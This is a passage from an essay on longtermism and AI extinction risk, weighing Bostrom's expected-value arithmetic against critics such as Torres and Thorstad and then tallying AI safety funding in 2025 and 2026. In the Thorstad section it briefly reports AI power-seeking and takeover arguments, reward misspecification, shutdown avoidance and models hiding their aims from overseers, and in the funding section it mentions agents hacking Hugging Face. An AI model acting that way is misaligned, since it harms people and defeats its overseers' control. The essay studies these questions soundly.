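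The paper revises Bostrom's four classes of catastrophe from 2002 and defines each in relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest it could ever achieve. Humanity may go extinct before it gets there. It may survive but never get there, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. It may get there in a way that wastes most of the opportunity, for example if machines without consciousness replace people. Or it may get there without wasting the opportunity but ruin its prospects afterwards. Bostrom considers the last three comparable in seriousness to extinction, because each could result in the loss of a similarly enormous amount of future value.

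Permanent stagnation is the hardest of these for outsiders to accept. Torres has imagined a world that gives up dangerous technology and lives happily in small green communities for as long as the Earth lasts. By Bostrom's definition, that world has suffered an existential catastrophe, as has one in which a nuclear war starves nine billion people. Bostrom argues that a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, which Torres's imagined world forgoes. He also uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth of any species, and writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

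In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres builds on this to argue that AI safety "as traditionally conceived" aims at a posthuman future. The early transhumanists needed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and superintelligent machines to reach their utopia, but realised that these could also kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields of research. Torres says Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead set out to make the technologies safe, focusing on superintelligence, which they thought could either deliver everything else they wanted or destroy it. Torres concludes that in this tradition an "aligned" AI is simply one that brings about the utopia, and calls the field's ultimate aims broadly "pro-extinctionist".

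Torres's history is largely right, but the conclusion goes too far. An AI system can preserve humanity's potential without fulfilling it. It might cure diseases and leave people to decide over the next thousand years whether they want to become anything else. Bostrom's definition rules out closing that option permanently but doesn't require people to take it, and the same paper recommends keeping options open because people may not yet know what a good future looks like. Torres is more convincing about a permanent ban. If a ban on superintelligence kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, Bostrom would have to count it as a catastrophe, even though many people who fear extinction would consider it a success.

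Some longtermists have moved away from Bostrom on this point. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a short post about an earlier booklet by Torres, concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that newer versions of longtermism escape them. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential and leaves open what that potential is. He proposes a "Long Reflection", a period for humanity to work out what to do with its future. The post points out that supporters of this idea want to hold off on transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until the reflection is over, and that it could end in a decision against both. Torres has called the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas in the literature, but it shows that a person can be a longtermist without having settled on a posthuman future.

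### The value of a very small reduction in risk

Bostrom takes his reason for putting extinction first from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because survivors of the first could have descendants for a billion years.

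To turn this into a calculation, Bostrom makes some simplifying assumptions. Lives usually have positive value, the values of different lives add up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He then supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a century, that makes

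10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

If someone reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, the expected benefit is the size of the benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it: 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

This is Bostrom's cautious version. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, he estimates room for at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and still finds that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs actually give a result ten billion times larger than that. At this scale even a mistake of ten orders of magnitude doesn't affect the conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of the method.)

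From these sums Bostrom derives a rule he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

### Torres's charge and Balwit's reply

In a 2021 Current Affairs essay, Torres asks readers to imagine two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the probability that 10¹⁴ people will exist in the future. The numbers come from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who had written that if there are "only" 10¹⁴ lives to come, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives saved. Torres says their view would require them to toss a coin to decide which button to press.

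The essay argues that such calculations excuse the neglect of living people. As evidence, it quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and his warning against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". On this reasoning, climate change could kill enormous numbers of people and still not be a priority, provided enough of civilisation survived to recover. The essay also quotes Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, in which he found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more.

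Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied that Torres had made longtermism look monstrous by quoting selectively. In one of her examples, Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but left out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to "standard utilitarians". In another, Torres quoted his remark that the collapse of civilisation would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but left out the next line, where he suggests that people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

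Balwit wrote that Beckstead values all lives equally and was discussing only how saving a life indirectly affects later generations. Other things are not equal in practice, because a donation goes much further in a poor country. Beckstead was an early member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. As a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year, he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty.

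In "A Harmful Idea", Torres reproduced much of Balwit's essay and replied almost paragraph by paragraph. Torres wrote that the criticism was of a theory, so it doesn't matter whether Bostrom personally believes it. Torres also argued that the words about standard utilitarians change little, because utilitarianism provides most of the case for longtermism anyway, and that the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays no role in Bostrom's thinking, while "existential risk" and "maxipok" are very important to it. Torres praised Beckstead's donations but held that a theory is flawed if it favours the rich even in principle, just as a theory that told people to kill babies would be flawed even if practical reasons always stopped them. Torres also denied ever saying that longtermists don't care about climate change.

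The omitted lines Balwit cites matter for judging what Bostrom and Beckstead think, and Torres's essays alone give a harsher picture of both men than their writings support. But Torres is right that the caveats do not change the theory's ranking. In the same paragraph of the 2013 paper as the line about feel-good projects, Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. Yet in the summary for policymakers at the top of the paper, he says that one can make a moral case for treating existential risk reduction as "strictly more important than any other global public good".

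Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who is himself very worried about AI, wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking the hundred-million-lives calculation literally as a guide to policy. Torres has borrowed one of his examples, in which the calculation seems to justify a nuclear strike on Germany.

The argument over quotations reflects an underlying disagreement about whether it is bad for a happy person never to exist. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. People would grieve for the children they wanted, but she thinks there would be a further loss, because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres disagrees, and gives the example of Jack, an imaginary man who could have been born two decades ago but never will be. Torres points out that Jack isn't suffering and nobody mourns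 him. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without settling it. If Torres is right, nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's sum should not be counted.

### Counting only people who are alive

Suppose that someone could reduce the risk of AI killing everyone in the near future by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive today, that would save 8 million lives in expectation, even if future generations are given no weight. A person who has never heard of longtermism, or who rejects it, could reasonably think this an excellent use of money.

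| Reduction in extinction risk | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives | Counting 8 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a percentage point | 100 million lives | 80 lives |
| A thousandth of a percentage point | 100 billion lives | 80,000 lives |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 trillion lives | 8 million lives |

The two counts differ by a factor of more than a million, which affects how extinction compares with other causes. If a donor counts only the living, a famine that will certainly kill ten million people is more urgent than a 0.1-percentage-point risk of extinction. If the donor uses Bostrom's count, no famine could be more urgent, because the same risk amounts to ten trillion expected lives lost, over a thousand times the number of people alive. A donor can therefore take extinction seriously without longtermism, but needs something like it to rank extinction above every present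 harm whatever the numbers.

GiveWell has estimated that about $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that rate, saving 8 million lives would cost $40 billion. For someone who counts only people alive today, AI safety work would therefore be the better buy only if it reduced extinction risk by 0.1 points for less than that. By the same count, the reduction of a millionth of a percentage point that Bostrom values at a hundred million lives would be worth about $400,000.

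This argument depends on whether the probabilities are credible. To cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, the risk must be at least that large, and research or regulation must be able to reduce it.

Counting only the living also doesn't tell anyone to slow AI down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does the calculation from this standpoint and includes the benefits. Some 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it they have about 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

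(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. More complicated versions let safety improve over time and usually recommend a delay of no more than a few years. They recommend never building it only if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the hope of living a thousand years, one of the oldest hopes in transhumanism. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the same formula would put the limit at a third. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people, as the model does, is the correct stance or the one he would endorse all things considered.

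In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström severely criticises Bostrom's paper. He was surprised that a founder of longtermism left out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

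Even so, the paper is awkward for both sides. Torres blames longtermists' willingness to gamble with the living on their concern for unborn people, but Bostrom defends a huge gamble by counting only the living. Safety research is worthwhile whether or not unborn people count, since any reduction in *x* lengthens lives on average. The case for pausing AI development depends much more on what a person expects to gain from AI.

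### Whether the dispute is about facts

Brennan believes the moral theory matters much less than Torres supposes. People who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerously powerful within decades. Brennan knows of no significant number of people who have reorganised their lives around the risk while thinking its chance is one in a billion. Philosophers in these movements do discuss Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify anything, but mostly as a paradox they would like to solve.

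Brennan also says that large funders take a "portfolio" approach, supporting some charities that help people now and others that mainly protect the future. The comparison is with an orchard, where a sensible picker takes the easy apples from many trees instead of stripping the fullest tree to its top branches. Even if the far future matters overwhelmingly, good opportunities to improve it may run out. (How the largest funders actually divide their money is a separate matter.)

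Climate change is Brennan's best example. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Brennan argues that anyone who took that figure and longtermism seriously should want far more drastic action than most governments are contemplating, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for such a ban because they think other dangers are larger, and Ord's estimate for AI is one in ten. Brennan concludes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it" and that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is over facts.

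If the chance of extinction from AI is as high as many longtermists believe, say one in ten, no special moral theory is needed to be alarmed. But most of the harm that climate scientists expect would fall well short of extinction. Someone who counts only the living gives full weight to deaths from heatwaves and failed harvests, while Bostrom's count, which includes possible future people, makes those deaths negligible unless they also affect humanity's long-term survival. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and the climate and still disagree about which should get additional funding.

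### Whether the probabilities are credible

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically estimated total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and that such estimates inevitably rely heavily on subjective judgement. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged longtermists on this point, using arguments that don't rely on eugenics, the Extropians or anyone's wealth.

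Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that their value adds up. He objects that Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a reduction in the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, and people now alive can do little about the risk in the year 900,000.

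The benefit in Bostrom's example is much smaller once the other dangers are included. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20 per cent a century, preventing extinction this century gains about five centuries of human life on average, counting this one, because another danger is likely to cause extinction soon. At a billion lives per century, that is five billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth about 50 lives, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's example.

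Thorstad applies the same corrections to a well-known estimate of the value of preventing engineered pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated in 2017 that spending $250 billion to reduce the danger by 1 per cent would, in the most favourable of their three models, cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. After Thorstad's corrections, and with a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is only 1 per cent a century, the corrected cost is between $13 and $50, and preventing pandemics is again more cost-effective than those charities. A higher total risk therefore lowers the value of surviving any single danger, which is the reverse of the usual argument.

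Longtermists can avoid this result if they believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there. Bostrom argues for such a drop on the grounds that colonies in space could survive the loss of one planet and that a superintelligent civilisation would foresee dangers better. Jaan Tallinn, quoted in Current Affairs, expects other risks to become much more manageable once people get AI right. Torres's criticism is stronger here than in the argument over quotations, because longtermists need some such hope to keep the astronomical numbers, and the most popular version relies on the same superintelligence that transhumanists have looked forward to since the 1990s.

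None of this affects the calculation for people now alive, which depends only on how likely AI is to kill them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main arguments that AI is likely to kill them. The argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will seek it and may permanently take control from humanity. Thorstad replies that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it, and can pursue some power without wanting all of it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want power so much that they don't mind what happens to everyone else.

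Thorstad finds the evidence for this weak. Researchers have documented AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and instead put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. But these were mostly simple systems that made limited mistakes. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

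Thorstad also discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which it can't do once it is shut down. Thorstad's counterexample is "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep forever. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there and stay. Either this is true and engineers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or it is absurd and counting options is a poor guide to what a real system will do.

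The Dreamland argument is better than the one about tumours. A model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it when working as an agent, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad aims would have reason to hide them. Häggström cites growing evidence that current models are beginning to show the situational awareness this deception would require.

Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophe they predict, not that AI is safe. A reader he persuades to lower Ord's estimate from one in ten to one in a hundred would still have a strong reason to act, since a 1 per cent chance of AI killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. At one in a million it amounts to 8,000, and many present harms would take priority. No experiment can yet show which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, so the choice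 between them depends heavily on the judgement of researchers, and a small number of donors have funded much of their work.

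## Who pays for work on AI extinction risk, and how much

Philanthropists gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025, and nearly three-quarters of it came from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that a few very rich people pay for much of the work on extinction risk. It is harder to establish whether those people neglect everything else, because the answer depends on the year and on how one classifies the grants.

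### Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring their own staff they worked with GiveWell to create a separate project. That project became Open Philanthropy and then, in November 2025, Coefficient Giving. It has given away $7 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

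In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that effective altruists increasingly fund one another. His main evidence is Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, which totalled about $840 million. Nearly $490 million, or 58 per cent, went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety. Global health and development received about $150 million, or 18 per cent.

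Davis took these figures from an outside database of effective altruist grants. A reply in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, an online discussion thread, explains that people rely on it because Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer publishes an overview of its giving and features only selected grants. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger gives a higher total than Davis's, writing that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. At least $160 million is therefore missing from the database, and outsiders can't tell what it paid for. Long-term risk received about 49 per cent of the total if none of the missing money went to it, and about 65 per cent if all of it did.

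The categories make an even bigger difference. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for "global health and wellbeing", far more than Davis's $150 million for global health. The larger figure covers tuberculosis drugs and lead poisoning, but also the welfare of farmed chickens and a campaign to build more housing in California. Existential risk is just as mixed a category, since it includes engineered pandemics as well as AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts work on engineered pandemics at $65 million in 2025 and AI at $351 million. The AI figure covers technical safety research, security and field-building, which means paying for fellowships, courses and institutes so that more people work on a subject.

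| Category | Source of the figure | 2025 grants | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-term and existential risk | Jacobin | $490 million | 49% |
| AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 35% |
| Technical AI safety alone | Coefficient Giving | $157 million | 16% |
| Global health and development | Jacobin | $150 million | 15% |
| Global health and wellbeing, including animals and housing | Coefficient Giving | over $400 million | over 40% |

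Critics can accurately say that existential risk got more than three times as much as global health, and defenders can accurately reply that technical AI safety got less than half as much as health and wellbeing. The fairest comparison is probably between all AI safety work and global health and development. AI safety got more than twice as much, so Davis is right about 2025.

By the time the Jacobin article appeared, however, the balance had changed. In July, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would raise the year's funding for the health charities GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's grants from all donors totalled $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its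 largest grant, $212 million towards some 90 million bed nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell added $64 million and estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths.

AI safety funding grew more slowly, but from a higher base. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to it in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. In August alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Global health and AI safety are therefore receiving similar sums in 2026, but this may not last. Coefficient Giving calls the health money a "one-off surge" and plans to keep expanding its AI work as long as it finds good opportunities.

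Beliefs about AI have also affected the malaria budget. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster on health partly because advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that such giving would matter less later. Its main reason is that it expects much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, although this depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

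These grants support Brennan's description of a portfolio, because a funder who applied Bostrom's arithmetic literally would never buy 90 million bed nets. Coefficient Giving's health grants rebut the charge that it ignores people alive today, but not the narrower charge that it ignores people AI already harms. AI doesn't cause malaria, and Coefficient Giving has no fund for algorithmic discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers.

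### The other donors

The most complete list of the rest is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which its compiler describes as best guesses from public information. The table shows the six funders in the bulletin with the largest expected spending in 2026.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna (Facebook) | $400 million | $1 billion |
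| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (Skype) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | $10 million | $20 million |

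With the smaller funders included, the total is roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals include some money twice because funders also give to one another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million because the bulletin adds up the public grants of two of Coefficient Giving's funds. If the guesses are right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total will fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026.

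Tallinn now also holds a good deal of cryptocurrency. In 2020 he promised to donate each year at least 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year. He says he gave $51 million in 2024. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are for reducing existential risk from AI, and Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

The bulletin leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for one of the first grant programmes in AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu coins that it valued at about $665 million. They were part of a vast quantity that the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him unasked. DAIR's reading list calls the gift a "TESCREAL donation" and quotes Politico's description of it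 as evidence of the rising financial power of AI-focused organisations. The gift was worth more than everything the bulletin lists for 2025, but it was a single gift for the institute to spend over many years, so it can't be added to annual figures.

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund briefly looked likely to rival Open Philanthropy. It opened in February 2022 and announced plans to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. Nick Beckstead ran it, and William MacAskill was an adviser. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's whole staff resigned. Grantees lost money they had counted on, and the people managing the bankruptcy sought to recover some of what the fund had already paid.

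Small donations add little to the money from these fortunes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which anybody could contribute to, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth a total of just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times that total. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing, and its successor is starting with about $1 million.

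### Investors in AGI, donors to AI safety

The AGI companies and the AI safety movement overlap financially, as Gebru and Torres contend. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Tallinn and Musk all invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. In 2015, Musk and Thiel were among those who pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations, and Open Philanthropy supplied $30 million of that from 2017. Fortune (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

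The overlap is clearest at Anthropic. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also invested. The people and organisations behind four of the six funders in the table above therefore helped to start a leading AGI company. Bankman-Fried led the second round, in which FTX invested $500 million. FTX's estate later sold the stake for $884 million to help repay customers.

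Personal ties reinforce the financial ones. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works at the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory together. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.)

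The donors say they invested for the sake of safety. Moskovitz gave this reason for his Anthropic stake in a New York Times profile published on the day the company went public. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of the profile. He had given money to OpenAI, then fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. Now he worries that Anthropic too is moving faster than society can control. His stake is worth billions whatever his motives, but a man who only wanted the money would have little reason to criticise the company in public as it listed.

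The overlap is also much weaker evidence of who finances the companies now. Anthropic's largest private investors include venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). Anthropic's listing raised more than $80 billion, over 600 times as much as its first funding round. The early money may have mattered disproportionately, because few others would have backed a new laboratory with no product. So the critics have a good case that people who feared AGI helped found the companies building it, but a weak case for saying that such people finance them today.

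Some of the sharpest complaints about effective altruism's closeness to AI companies now come from people who want to stop AGI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) says the movement has grown too close to the companies to lead the opposition to them. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

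Under an October 2026 policy, Coefficient Giving will immediately donate any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is one step toward separating its grants from the companies' profits, but the policy covers only future equity, so it doesn't affect Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

### What the stock listings could add

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Transformer had put the same pledge at about $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

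Less than four weeks before the listing, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each co-founder held about 240 million shares. The listing price raised the value of each holding from $14 billion to about $20 billion, and the value of the pledge could fall as quickly.

Employees have also promised donations. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered to match early hires' donations of shares three to one, and that the company says roughly half its staff take part in donation matching. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. Little of that seems meant for research on extinction. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company, and it lists AI's effects on the labour market as one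 possible use of the fund.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The bulletin's guess is that about a quarter of that will go to AI safety.

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public as planned, their wealth would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. She assumed that the owners would spend a tenth of those assets each year. Berger told Smith that spending at that rate would add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, equal to four or five Gates Foundations.

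The $40 billion is a conditional figure for giving to every cause, from opera houses to malaria, though people have since wrongly repeated it as a forecast for AI safety or for Coefficient Giving. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to his own organisation. He estimated that the total would be less than a tenth of all American giving. But even 5 per cent of it would give AI safety $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in the bulletin together expect to spend in 2026.

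Several things could prevent this. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Many effective altruists pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, but the pledge isn't legally binding. Torres told Transformer that "value drift", the fading of people's commitments over time, had already affected leading figures in the movement. New donors may also prefer other causes. Peter Singer, who has influenced many of them, sees the windfall as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty.

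A further problem, which Stan (2026) identifies in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, is that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. When OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, to help investigate. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Berger says that such organisations would clearly not exist without philanthropy, because governments have moved slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. That is a fair defence of the grant, but a crash in AI shares would still shrink the budgets of the companies' critics just when investors were pressing the companies to cut costs.

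### Money for work on present harms

Older foundations, whose fortunes come from other industries, pay for much of the work on the harms AI does now. The largest include the Ford Foundation (cars), the MacArthur Foundation (insurance) and the Omidyar Network (eBay). They often act together. In 2017 the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and the investor Reid Hoffman were the main backers of a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 those three and seven other foundations, not all of them from the 2023 group, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects such as democracy, work, education and culture.

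DAIR depends on the same foundations. Gebru started it in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Critics and defenders of extinction research both rely on rich people's money, though in very different amounts.

Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving spent three and a half times that amount on AI safety in 2025 and expects to spend ten times that amount in 2026. Its grant to Resolution was 43 times DAIR's launch funding. These figures make it easy to believe Gebru's complaint that researchers with her priorities struggle for money.

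But the gap doesn't show that extinction research took money from work on present harms. Ford's endowment is about $16 billion. Transformer's comparison put Moskovitz's wealth at about $10 billion in early 2026. Ford could match what he spends on AI safety if its trustees ranked AI above the foundation's other causes. They have chosen not to, and longtermists didn't force that choice. Joint programmes also account for only part of the spending on present harms. A civil rights group that sues over a false arrest based on face recognition pays its lawyers from its general budget, and a sociologist who studies delivery apps draws a university salary. Neither cost appears in a list of AI grants. Extinction research has fewer such sources of funding, although some governments now pay for it too. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

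Companies have far more money than any of these funders, and a few hundred million dollars for AI ethics or AI safety is small by the industry's standards. Anthropic's listing alone raised more than forty times the bulletin's forecast for philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026, and about 160 times Humanity AI's entire five-year budget. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, which is twice Humanity AI's average annual budget.

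Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on safety research, because they don't publish full accounts of it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

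### What grant totals cannot show

The category a grant is filed under is a poor guide to the work it funds. Open Philanthropy's records for 2025 list $1.6 million for the London Initiative for Safe AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and support for a global health team at the research group Rethink Priorities under "Effective Giving & Careers". A search limited to the AI and global health categories would miss both grants.

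Some money correctly labelled as AI safety funding supports work that is not only about extinction. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. Epoch compiles statistics on AI progress, which people use whether or not they fear the technology. Redwood's research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their owners also has broader uses. Funders backed Redwood because they feared an AI takeover, but in July its staff were investigating a hack that had already happened. That work could be counted under extinction risk or present harms, and the choice would change both totals.

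Funding totals also mix different kinds of promise. A foundation may "commit" $70 million to be paid over two years, "approve" a grant that it pays later, or "direct" money that belongs to somebody else. Coefficient Giving uses all three verbs for its yearly totals. A pledge of shares is even less certain, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered when the fortune behind it collapsed within days.

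Above all, a total can't show what would have happened without the money. Berger thinks Redwood would not exist. A grant adds the same amount to the total whether it went to a researcher who already feared extinction and might have worked on it anyway, perhaps unpaid or at a university, or to one who might otherwise have chosen a different problem.

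## Whether the money shapes what AI risk researchers study and believe

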